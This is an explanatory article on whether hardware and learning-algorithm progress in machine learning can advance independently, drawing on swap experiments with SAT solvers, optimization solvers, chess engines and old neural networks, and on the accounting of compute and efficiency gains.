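# Whether hardware and learning algorithms in machine learning can progress independently

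## What independent progress would mean

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Most systems now called AI are neural networks, and they have improved through work on both hardware and algorithms. Engineers have built machines that do more arithmetic per second and per dollar, and researchers have found learning methods that produce better results with the same amount of arithmetic. Whether either could keep improving if the other stopped depends a good deal on what "independent" means, because the word covers several claims that are easy to confuse. Distinguishing them requires some understanding of what a machine does while a network learns.

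### How a network learns

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength, or "weight". Data enters at the first layer, and every later layer transforms what it receives. Training sets the weights by repeating one short cycle many times.

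AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* implements the whole cycle in about 200 lines of Python with no outside libraries. Its network has roughly 4,000 weights and learns to generate plausible first names. At each of 1,000 steps, the program takes one real name and runs the network along it letter by letter. This forward pass produces a probability for every possible next letter. The program then computes the loss, a single number that is high when the network gave the true next letter a low probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the name. A blind guess among 27 symbols gives a loss of about 3.3, and a probability of one half gives about 0.7. In the backward pass, or backpropagation, the program starts from the loss and applies the chain rule back through every addition and multiplication. This produces the gradient, which is how fast the loss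 would rise if each weight rose a little. Finally, an optimizer moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Karpathy uses Adam, a common optimizer that keeps running averages of each weight's gradients and of their squares.

A learning algorithm, in the broad sense, is the whole method for turning data into a trained model. It consists of the architecture (how the layers fit together), the learning rule, the optimizer, and the training recipe, such as how quickly the step size shrinks during training.

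### What the machine does, and how to count it

Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), divided a digital computer into a store, an executive unit that carries out individual operations, and a control that makes sure the instructions are obeyed in the right order. Today the store is the memory, and the processor does the rest. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) points out that memory and arithmetic are separate in a general-purpose processor (CPU), and data has to move between them constantly. An accelerator is a chip that gives up some generality to do a narrower set of operations much faster. For neural networks, the most important operation is multiplying large tables of numbers. The usual examples of accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) and tensor processing units (TPUs). According to Bengio and colleagues, the first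 stage of training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of them for weeks or months.

Training computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the forward pass takes 2 of these, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many. A network with a billion weights that reads 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

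How long that takes depends on the chip's peak speed and on utilization, the share of that peak that the program achieves. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) defines the usual version, "model FLOPs utilization", as the operations per second that the model itself requires, divided by the combined peak of all the chips. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady training on NVIDIA's B300, which has a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one B300 would need nearly three days for the billion-weight network above, compared with about fifteen hours at its peak. Other runs have higher utilization, such as the 46% that *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists for Google's PaLM on 6,144 TPUs.

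Utilization also depends on the network, not just the chip. On the same four NVIDIA H100 GPUs, *Neurograf v1* (2026) found it low for a network of 160 million weights, highest for middle-sized ones, and lower again at 6 billion. A small network requires so little arithmetic per step that fixed overhead, such as starting each operation and synchronizing the GPUs, takes up much of the time.

### Three claims under one word

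The weakest claim is that learning algorithms are portable, meaning that the same algorithm can run on any general-purpose machine. Turing argued that a digital computer with enough storage can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states, so that, "considerations of speed apart", nobody needs a new machine for each new computation. His argument doesn't cover analog machines, which compute with continuous physical quantities. Users of *microgpt* have in effect tested the claim. One of them, chanjoongx, reported under Karpathy's file that a version with gradients worked out by hand in NumPy, a Python library for arithmetic on tables, ran about 250 times as fast as the step-by-step original. A version on a recent GPU was slower than the NumPy version because the tables were only 16 by 16, and starting each operation took much longer than the arithmetic itself.

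A stronger claim is that the ranking of algorithms is the same on every machine. A different and perhaps even stronger claim is that the rate of progress in either hardware or algorithms does not depend on progress in the other.

Algorithms can be portable even when their ranking and the amount of progress they represent depend on the machine. *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (Shahriar, 2026) timed nine small image-recognition networks on an NVIDIA L4 GPU and on a laptop CPU. All nine ran on both. ResNet18, a design from 2016, was the fastest on the GPU at 3.0 milliseconds per image but seventh on the CPU (one thread) at 127. MobileNetV3-Small, from 2019, was fifth on the GPU at 6.4 milliseconds and first on the CPU at 14.2. Their accuracy on the easiest of the three test sets differed by less than half a percentage point. Going from the 2016 design to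 the 2019 one therefore made recognition about nine times as fast on the CPU but about half as fast on the GPU. The newer network does about a thirtieth of the arithmetic, which reduced its running time only on the CPU. These timings are for finished networks handling one image at a time, with 16-bit arithmetic on the GPU and 32-bit on the CPU, and tuned software might narrow the gaps. They are still a fair counterexample to any claim that a ranking or a speedup holds on every machine.

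The effect also appears in language models. *MobileLLM-Flash* (2026) ranked 100 designs by FLOP count and by speed on a Samsung phone, and found that the two rankings agreed only moderately, with rank correlations of 0.46 and 0.55, where 1 means the same order.

Researchers who compare training methods face the same difficulty. AlgoPerf is a benchmark that measures how quickly training algorithms reach a fixed quality target, and the paper that introduced it, *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), requires all entrants to use one standardized machine. Counting steps instead of seconds would remove the machine from the comparison, but it would also hide real differences, since one algorithm may use time when the accelerator would otherwise be idle and another may save memory and so process more examples at once. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled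 and colleagues, 2026) re-scored the latest round of 13 entries by steps, and some methods that take better but slower steps gained slightly. Software also affected the results, as the winning method reached its targets on a different set of tasks when it was rewritten for a different programming library.

As for pace, a model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) shows what dependence would look like. It sets

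dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

where A is the efficiency of the best algorithms, E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments, β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ reflects how much the experiments matter. Independent pace would require λ = 0. If λ were 0.5, cutting experimental compute to a quarter would halve the speed at which algorithms improve. The model treats experimental compute as the only input to research, partly for simplicity, so it illustrates the dependence and does not measure it. There is some historical support: Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a post from a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that the largest past advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

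### A test for separability

Hardware and algorithm are *separable* when the best choice of each does not depend on the choice of the other. They are *coupled* when the gain from improving one depends on the state of the other. Dorigo, Vischia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Co-Design of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems*, put this in a form that one can check. They write mainly about particle detectors and the software that analyses their data, but the mathematics carries over. Let h stand for the hardware, s for the software, and f(h, s) for something one wants to make small, such as training time. The problem is *block-decomposable* if

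f(h, s) = Φ(A(h), B(s))

with Φ increasing in both arguments. A(h) is then a score for the hardware alone and B(s) a score for the software alone. Whatever software is in use, lowering A lowers f, so a chip designer can minimize A without knowing anything about B, and the reverse holds for the algorithm researcher. Their contrasting case adds an interaction term,

f(h, s) = A(h) + B(s) + hᵀMs

in which the matrix M records how particular hardware choices and particular software choices help or hurt each other.

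Some invented numbers show the difference.

| Case (lower is better) | Old machine, old algorithm | Old machine, new algorithm | New machine, old algorithm | New machine, new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-decomposable (hours) | 100 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| With an interaction term (cost) | 20 | 23 | 22 | 16 |

In the upper row, the old algorithm needs 100 units of arithmetic and the new one needs 25, while the old machine does one unit an hour and the new one does five. Running time is the amount of arithmetic multiplied by the hours per unit, so reducing either one shortens the running time, whatever the value of the other. The new algorithm is four times as fast as the old one on either machine, and the new machine is five times as fast as the old one with either algorithm, so the algorithm and hardware teams could work independently.

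In the lower row, 0 stands for old and 1 for new, so hᵀMs reduces to a single number M that is added only when both sides are new. If A is 10 for the old machine and 12 for the new, B is 10 for the old algorithm and 13 for the new, and M is −9, then the old pair has a cost of 20 and the new pair a cost of 16. A researcher who tries the new algorithm on the old machine sees the cost rise to 23 and drops the algorithm. A chip designer who tests the new machine with the old algorithm sees it rise to 22 and drops the machine, so neither finds the new pair. Dorigo and colleagues measure such a loss by dividing the best joint result by the average result of optimizing one side at a time. Starting from the old pair, the ratio is 16/20, or 0.8, where 1 would mean no loss.

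Checking whether the gains add up is a poor test for coupling, because the result depends on the scale used. In the upper row, the new algorithm saves 75 hours on the old machine and only 15 on the new one, but it reduces the time by the same ratio on both, so the apparent interaction disappears on a logarithmic scale. Dorigo and colleagues give the corresponding warning about tests that rely on mixed derivatives. A reversed ranking is better evidence, because no change of scale can remove it, and Shahriar's timings contain one.

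Even when f decomposes, a shared limit can couple hardware and algorithm. In machine learning, the examples that an algorithm processes at once must fit in the GPU's memory, which rules out some combinations of the two. Whether a problem is separable can also depend on how engineers set it up. In one proposed detector, software whose only input is which tubes fired needs retuning whenever the tubes move. If the software also receives each tube's position, it works for any layout and the problem becomes separable, though Dorigo and colleagues add that such a reformulation is not always feasible.

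### The shorthand of effective compute

Discussions of AI progress usually assume the decomposable form. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the common definition of effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. If a new method reaches the same result with a quarter of the FLOP, adopting it quadruples a lab's effective compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the compute needed for a given level of capability. It estimates that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

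Using the product assumes that the gain from a new method is the same at every scale. On a plot of capability against the logarithm of training compute, the new method's line must be the old one shifted to the left. If the new line is steeper, the multiplier (called the compute-equivalent gain) grows with the compute budget, and "700 times" may hold only at GPT-2's level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller account would have to include this dependence on scale. Epoch AI adds that much of the measured gain may come from better training data, in which case the multiplier overstates the progress in learning algorithms.

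The shorthand also treats all FLOPs as equivalent. Suppose a new algorithm halves the number of operations but suits the chip badly, so utilization falls from 40% to 15%. Effective compute has doubled by this measure, but training takes a third longer.

### The case for separation

Scaling laws provide the best argument that hardware and algorithms really can advance apart. These are fitted curves that relate a model's loss to its size and its data, usually in the form

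L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, and L₀ a floor that no amount of scaling removes. Training costs about C = 6ND operations. For a fixed C, a larger network means less data, and the best balance has N growing as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting these back leaves a law in compute alone:

L ≈ L₀ + K/C^κ, with κ = αβ/(α+β).

The scaling curve relates loss to compute, C, without referring to a chip. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) reads C as "logical compute", the work the model implies, regardless of how or on what machine it is done. Hardware enters through a separate equation, in which energy equals logical compute divided by efficiency. On this reading, a chip designer only has to reduce the energy each operation uses, and the additional operations this allows will lower the loss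 along the curve. With κ = 0.063, the value Lu uses for illustration, ten times the compute removes about 14% of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes some 60,000 times the compute. As evidence for this reading, Lu points out that the same kind of curve has remained useful through changes of architecture, number format and sparsity (leaving out part of the arithmetic). *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated research, relies on the same idea when it scores training FLOP as a measure of resource use that is independent of hardware and implementation speed.

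The argument is good for the loss. Two machines that carry out the same operations to the same precision produce the same model, so the brand of chip should not affect the result. The argument is weaker on cost. Lu defines logical compute using a hypothetical dense version of the model with uniform precision, and assigns whatever a sparse or low-precision method saves to the efficiency term, so some of the separation is true by definition. Lu splits efficiency into factors for silicon, number formats, architecture and systems, and concedes that these interact strongly in practice. Since architecture is part of the learning algorithm and silicon is part of the hardware, the two remain coupled through cost, even though the scaling law separates them.

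### Kind of hardware and amount of compute

The scaling-law argument supports independence from the *kind* of hardware, meaning which operations, memory sizes and number formats a machine handles efficiently. It doesn't support independence from the *amount* of compute, meaning the number of operations someone can run, because that amount is the only variable left in the formula.

People who say that algorithms "depend on hardware" may mean the kind of hardware or the amount. Shahriar's reversed ranking is an example of dependence on kind, because the networks and their operation counts stayed the same while the machine changed. Wen and colleagues (2026), cited by Kasimbeg and colleagues, provide an example of dependence on amount. In language-model training, an optimizer called Muon did best on short runs, but two others, SOAP and Kron, overtook it on longer ones. The longer run changed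 the order without requiring a different chip.

New machines usually change speed and memory together, which makes their effects hard to separate afterward. When AlgoPerf's organizers replaced eight older V100 GPUs with four A100s, each chip became faster and its memory grew from 16 to 40 gigabytes. The extra speed allows more operations per hour. The extra memory lets an algorithm process more examples at a time on each chip, which favours some algorithms over others.

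## Testing old and new algorithms on old and new machines

Comparing a system from 1999 with one from 2019 shows the total progress, but not how much came from the machine and how much from the algorithm, because both changed. A *swap experiment* addresses this by running old and new algorithms on both old and new machines. The four results, like those in each row of invented numbers above, help show whether the two gains reinforce each other. The experiment needs old programs that still run and a task that hasn't changed. Machine learning has few of either, and the most careful example comes from a neighbouring field.

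### SAT solvers on machines of 1999 and 2019

A SAT solver takes a logical formula made of true-or-false variables and searches for values that make the whole formula true. Researchers have used the same file format for these formulas since 1993, so a program from the 1990s can still read a modern problem. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on two computers, one with a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and the other with Intel Xeon processors from 2019. They gave each solver 900 seconds for each of 200 formulas. The old solvers were hard to find. The source code of one, siege, seems to be lost, so they used a surviving compiled copy.

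When a series of guesses leads to a contradiction, all six solvers identify which guesses were responsible and add a rule that excludes that combination. The later generation also simplifies formulas more thoroughly, restarts more often and discards rules that aren't useful.

| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
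| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| *Average of the old solvers* | | 53 | 80 |
| *Solved by at least one old solver* | | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| *Average of the new solvers* | | 94 | 191 |
| *Solved by at least one new solver* | | 124 | 198 |

On average, the old solvers solved 27 more formulas on the new machine than on the old one, while on the old machine the new solvers solved 41 more than the old solvers. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) cites the result in support of the same conclusion. The margin is small, though, and depends on the measure. The best new solver solves 106 formulas on the old machine, and the best old solver solves 93 on the new machine. If a formula counts as solved when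 any of the three solvers solves it, the new solvers on the old machine and the old solvers on the new machine both solve 124.

The new solvers on the new machine solved 191 formulas. If the separate gains from the solvers and the machine had added up, the total would have been 121, and if they had multiplied, it would have been about 142. Of the 138 formulas gained over the old solvers on the old machine, 27 came with the new machine alone, 41 with the new solvers alone, and 70 only with both.

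The 70 extra formulas don't prove that hardware and algorithm are coupled, because the number of formulas solved within a time limit can show a combined gain even when running times are perfectly separable. Suppose the new machine were ten times as fast on every formula and the new solvers were also ten times as fast, with no interaction. A formula that takes the old pair ten hours would take an hour after either upgrade, still well over the limit, but only six minutes after both. If many formulas are about that hard, the count jumps only when both upgrades are in place. The set that Fichte and colleagues used does bunch around a middling difficulty, because its designers sampled it that way. The ceiling of 200 formulas is not the problem, since the new pair left only 9 unsolved and a harder set might have shown an even larger combined gain.

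The changes in ranking are harder to dismiss. On the 1999 machine, siege was the worst of the six solvers, solving about half as many formulas as Grasp. On the 2019 machine, it was the best of the old solvers, while Grasp solved only three more formulas than before. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, came first on the new machine and last among the new solvers on the old one.

An even clearer example comes from a set of solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, which Fichte and colleagues ran for comparison. Knuth wrote them in a uniform style, without optimizing for particular hardware. One is a plain backtracking solver that does not learn from dead ends. It can run with or without a preprocessor that simplifies the formula first. On the 1999 machine, adding the preprocessor reduced the number of formulas solved from 6 to 4. On the 2019 machine, it raised the number from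 4 to 45. The small numbers are noisy (the plain solver did worse on the faster machine), but a gain of 41 is too large to be noise. Anyone who had tried this combination on the old machine would have had good reason to drop the preprocessor.

It is less clear whether these reversals reflect the kind of hardware or the amount of compute. Fichte and colleagues are not sure why MapleSat19 did poorly on the old machine, but they suspect its data structures, its learning and restarting policy, and its heavy tuning for modern processors. The faster machine also performs far more operations in 900 seconds, and some methods may need a long run before they help. Giving the 1999 machine a proportionally longer time limit would help separate the two explanations.

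The set-up understates the hardware gain, because every solver ran on a single thread with at most 512 megabytes of memory on both machines. The new computer's parallel cores and most of its 128 gigabytes went unused. The choice of formulas also favours the newer solvers, because the formulas come from competitions held in 2009 and 2012 and developers have since used them to tune their solvers.

### Optimization solvers and the figure of 450 billion

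Mixed-integer optimization has the most striking speedups. The task is to minimize a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers, as in many scheduling problems. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (Mazumder and Radchenko, 2016) cites a machine-independent speedup of 780,000 for solvers between 1991 and 2015 and a hardware speedup of about 570,000 between 1993 and 2015. Multiplying the two gives about 450 billion. With a speedup that large, a problem that now takes one second would once have taken some 14,000 years, so nobody can have measured the combined speedup directly.

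Multiplication is legitimate under one condition. Write T(m, s) for the running time on machine m with solver s. Then it is always true that

T(old, old) / T(new, new) = [T(old, old) / T(new, old)] × [T(new, old) / T(new, new)]

The first factor is the gain from new hardware with the old solver, and the second is the gain from the new solver on the new machine. The equation holds even if hardware and solver interact strongly, as long as both factors are measured this way. The 450 billion figure instead combines a solver speedup with an overall estimate of hardware progress. This requires assuming that the old solver gained as much from new machines as computing in general did, which amounts to assuming no interaction.

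Actual timings give a much smaller hardware factor. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran an old version of the solver CPLEX on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern Intel i7. On 33 linear problems (the simpler kind, without whole-number variables), the new machine was 21 times as fast on average, ranging from 16 to 47. A second test with a different method gave about 20. The difference in periods can hardly account for the gap between 20 and 570,000. The gap exists partly because old code doesn't benefit from many hardware improvements. Higher clock speeds and faster memory help any program, but a program must be recompiled to use new instructions and redesigned to use parallel cores.

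To measure progress in algorithms, Koch and colleagues compared the best solvers of about 2001 with the best of about 2020 on the same modern computer. The new solvers were about 9 times as fast on linear problems and 50 times as fast on mixed-integer ones. Multiplying by the hardware factor of 20 gives combined speedups of about 180 and 1,000. The figure for linear problems follows the chain above fairly closely, but the one for mixed-integer problems uses the hardware factor from the linear tests. On nine problems, they directly compared the old solvers on the old machine with the new solvers on the new machine, and the speedup ranged from 33 to 43,725. They couldn't test the new solvers on the old machine because the programs won't run on it.

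Averages like these also depend on how one counts problems that the old solvers fail to finish. On one standard collection, a time limit of one hour gives a speedup of 37 and a limit of 24 hours gives 335. Counting each failure as a hundred times the 24-hour limit gives 8,125. Koch and colleagues therefore kept the factor of 50 for problems that both generations could solve, and reported separately that no old solver could solve 149 of the collection's 240 problems within 24 hours on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for these. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the joint gain since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude, a range whose width is unsurprising given how much the treatment of unsolved problems changes the average.

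Better algorithms can also reduce the benefit of new hardware. A mixed-integer solver splits a problem into a tree of smaller ones, and most newer methods are designed to shrink that tree. Of 339 test problems, the old solvers finished 2 without splitting and the new ones finished 25. Chip makers, meanwhile, have mostly added cores, which solvers use mainly to work on many branches at once. A smaller tree leaves less work for the extra cores, and Koch and colleagues call the two lines of development "to a certain extent now non-synergistic".

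As of 2020, they knew of no leading solver that used GPUs, which suit dense tables of numbers, whereas the tables in these problems are mostly zeros. Solvers have since moved to GPUs by using a different family of algorithms, first-order methods, which mainly multiply matrices by vectors. Tests of the old solvers therefore could not have shown how useful GPUs could be for these problems. In *GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming* (2026), one first-order solver running on GPUs was 2.6 times as fast as the interior-point method of Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, on 992 linear problems at moderate precision, and 2.1 times as fast at high precision.

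### Chess and adaptation to bigger computers

Even a clean swap between old and new machines can give two different answers about the same algorithm. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explained why in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). Programmers design newer chess programs for the bigger computers that run them. Christiano therefore distinguishes between better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers.

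Two matches between an old program and a new one would show whether software and hardware interact. In the first, the old program runs on old hardware, and the experimenter reduces the new program's compute until the two play equally well. In the second, the new program runs on new hardware, and the experimenter gives the old program more compute until it catches up. In Christiano's made-up example, the new program wins with 1% of the old hardware, a gain of 100 times, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware. The two ratios would be the same if software and hardware did not interact, but the larger one also includes the new program's adaptation to new hardware.

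*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) reports a version of the second match. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Over the same eight years, a good desktop processor became about 8 times as fast at running Stockfish. The software gain was equal to five doublings of compute, and the hardware gain to three. The faster hardware closed half of the rating gap between the two versions as measured by an independent rating list, but 30% of the much larger gap found in the Stockfish team's own tests. All the games were fast, with 30 seconds or less on the clock.

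To approximate running a new algorithm on an old machine, hippke limited Stockfish 8 to the compute of a 1997 desktop computer. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, its rating fell only from 3,400 to about 3,000. *Measuring hardware overhang* describes the method, which limited how many positions the program could examine while keeping its memory constant. This tests how performance depends on the amount of compute, but not the effect of any other differences in a 1997 processor.

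### A neural network from 1989

In 2022, Karpathy informally tested an old learning algorithm on a new machine. He rebuilt a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten zip code digits, one of the first practical uses of backpropagation. The network had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on the processor of Karpathy's laptop, so the new machine was roughly 3,000 times as fast. Because the original images are lost, Karpathy used shrunken digits from a later collection. His copy made 82 errors on 2,007 test images, compared with 102 for the original.

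He then updated the network's training but kept its size the same. A modern loss function slightly increased the errors, to 87, and a modern optimizer reduced them to 72. Shifting the training images by up to a pixel, to give the network more variety, reduced the errors to 43. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, and using a simpler formula for each unit's output reduced them to 32. Training now took almost four times as long, with 80 passes through the images instead of 23, and would have taken nearly 12 days on the 1989 workstation.

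Nobody ran the later methods on the workstation, but the error count would probably be the same there, since the same operations produce the same network. Hardware and algorithm look nearly separable for this network on these two machines. Moving to the laptop changed the training time. The later methods changed the number of errors and made training take four times as long, a ratio that should be about the same on either machine.

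Karpathy also tried an A100, a large data-centre GPU, but it was slower than the laptop. This is most likely because the network is tiny and the 1989 recipe trains on one image at a time, which leaves most of the GPU idle. Karpathy estimated that processing all the images at once would make training another 100 times as fast, but this means changing the algorithm as well as the hardware.

The amount of compute mattered too. After reaching 32 errors, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. A miniature vision transformer, a much newer architecture, did no better at the same size, and many other inventions since 1989 only help in much larger networks. Training on seven times as many images reduced the errors to 24. He concluded that further significant gains would probably need a larger network, and that someone sent back to 1989 would eventually need a bigger computer to make progress.

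### Fewer operations to match AlexNet

The best-known early measurement of algorithmic progress in neural networks leaves out hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) counts the operations needed to train a network to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. That number fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, would have made hardware 11 times as efficient over the same period. The most efficient network in 2019, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass.

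The factor of 44 depends on details of training. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30. Shrinking the step size more smoothly often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient.

Hernandez and Brown observe that hardware and algorithmic gains multiply, which would make the joint gain about 480-fold. Multiplying them is safe for a count of operations, but for training time it also requires utilization to stay the same, and it may not, judging by Shahriar's timings. Hernandez and Brown also estimate that the effective compute of the largest training runs grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018, which matches a 300,000-fold growth in actual compute multiplied by a 25-fold gain in efficiency. This estimate applies an efficiency gain measured at AlexNet's level of performance to far larger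 runs, although some algorithmic gains change with scale.

Measuring progress in dollars captures the joint effect of hardware and algorithms but does not show how much each factor contributed. In DawnBench, a public competition, the cost of training an image classifier to the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown had found only a tenfold fall in the operations needed for that accuracy. Cheaper cloud computing, better chips and higher utilization also lowered the price.

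### Crediting joint gains

When gains interact, the credit each one gets depends on which is counted first. In the SAT averages, if the new machine is counted first, it accounts for 27 of the 138 extra formulas and the new solvers for the other 111. If the solvers are counted first, they account for 41 and the machine for 97. Hardware's share is therefore about 20% or 70%, and neither order is more correct. Crediting each with its larger figure is a mistake, because 111 and 97 add up to 208, which is more than the 138 formulas gained.

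Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that some estimates of progress in language models make this mistake. He mainly questions a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithmic progress was worth about a factor of four per year. Amodei's definition includes ways of running a model more efficiently on the hardware. Byrnes stresses that he has never trained a language model and is guessing at what Amodei counted, but the accounting problem is real whether or not Amodei made this mistake.

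In one of Byrnes's examples, a company training at 60% utilization buys more chips. The connections between the chips become a bottleneck, utilization drops to 40%, and engineers work until it is back at 60%. Suppose the company doubled its chips. Useful computation first rises by a third, from 60% to 80% of the old cluster's peak (2 × 40%). The engineers then raise it by half, to 120%, double the original amount. Someone who credits the chips with a factor of 2 and the engineers with a factor of 1.5 would calculate a threefold increase instead.

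The other example is low-bit arithmetic, which represents numbers less precisely so that a chip can process more of them. A new chip supports a less precise format, and researchers find a way to train in it without losing much quality, which lowers the price of training by a factor of 1.3. If the hardware gain already includes the chip's higher peak speed, also counting the method as an algorithmic gain of 1.3 counts the same improvement twice and gives a total of 1.69. In the simplest case, neither the chip nor the method lowers the price without the other, so the gain can't be divided between them.

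Byrnes would put both examples under hardware. This avoids the double counting, and he has a good argument that such work can't drive exponential progress by itself, because utilization can't exceed 100% and a number can't have fewer than one bit. But it makes hardware progress look less dependent on engineers' work than it is. In the first example, without that work, the company would have got only a third more computation from twice as many chips.

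Byrnes applies his view to nanochat, Karpathy's compact program for training a small chatbot that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. By Karpathy's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 TPUs for a week, which cost about $43,000, while nanochat takes three hours on eight H100 GPUs and costs $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this reduction might break down as follows.

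| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | Extrapolated from Epoch AI's trend of 30% more FLOP per dollar each year |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | Guess |
| Tuning for the hardware and set-up | 2.5 | Guess |
| Better training data | 8 | Guess |

Only the total is based on actual training times and prices. The hardware factor is a general trend, not a comparison of these two machines. The three guesses bring the product to 600, and Byrnes says he did not check the split in detail. He also notes that GPUs have become better suited to the transformer, the architecture behind both models, in ways that peak FLOP per dollar may not show. This gain comes from the hardware and the algorithm jointly.

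The reported figures allow an exact split between the price of a chip-hour and the number of chip-hours. Training GPT-2 took 5,376 chip-hours at $8 each, and training nanochat takes 24 at about $3. The price fell by a factor of 2.6 and the number of chip-hours by a factor of 224. The second factor still combines the effects of faster chips with those of better algorithms, tuning and data.

Other estimates differ widely from Byrnes's. His factors for learning algorithms and data, the two that would reduce the number of operations, multiply to 40, far below the 700 that Cunningham and colleagues estimate. Some of the difference may come from what counts as matching GPT-2, but swapping one component at a time could replace much of the guesswork. Training GPT-2 with its original recipe and data on eight H100s would measure the hardware's contribution. Changing only the data would then show how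 much of the remaining improvement comes from the learning algorithm.

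## How one learning algorithm runs on many kinds of machine

A swap experiment requires the old training recipe to run on the new chip. For neural networks it usually can, because several layers of software translate the researcher's program into instructions for a particular machine. Each layer hides some hardware details and exposes others.

### From a line of Python to the chip

PyTorch and JAX are Python libraries for writing neural networks. In both, the main step of a network layer is a single line, y = x @ w, which multiplies a table of data x by a table of weights w. Each number in the result is a sum of products,

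y_ij = x_i1·w_1j + x_i2·w_2j + … + x_in·w_nj

so multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 takes a billion multiplications and nearly as many additions. The line names no chip. It leaves the order of the additions, the placement of the tables in memory and often the precision of the arithmetic to the software below.

PyTorch first turns a line of code into an operator, which has a fixed meaning but no fixed implementation. For each kind of chip, software called a backend matches operators with kernels, the small chip-specific programs that do the work. Nvidia provides tuned kernels for matrix multiplication in a closed library called cuBLAS. On Huawei's Ascend accelerators, the backend maps the same operators to kernels in CANN, Huawei's own software (Yu, 2026, *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*). The researcher may notice nothing unless a kernel is missing,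 in which case the program may stop with an error or, without warning, run the operation on the CPU, which is usually far slower.

PyTorch normally runs each operation as soon as it reaches it. JAX programs for TPUs, and PyTorch programs that use the PyTorch/XLA add-on, use a compiler called XLA instead. The software records a series of operations as a graph, which XLA translates into TPU instructions. Working from the graph, the compiler can merge neighbouring operations and avoid sending intermediate results to memory and back. But the compiled program only works for arrays of a fixed size. If the input length keeps changing, XLA may have to recompile each time, which slows training without producing an error message.

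A matrix multiplication kernel splits the matrices into tiles that fit in the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units. It loads and multiplies each pair of tiles, then adds the result to a running total. The best tile size depends on the chip, so a kernel that is fast on one chip may be slow on another. On an Ascend chip, one unit multiplies matrices, another handles simpler operations on lists of numbers, and a third moves data. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute on training a very large model with these chips, reports 206,503 kernel launches in one profiled training step. The ordinary matrix multiplications took 0.84 milliseconds each on average and kept the matrix unit busy about 85% of that time.

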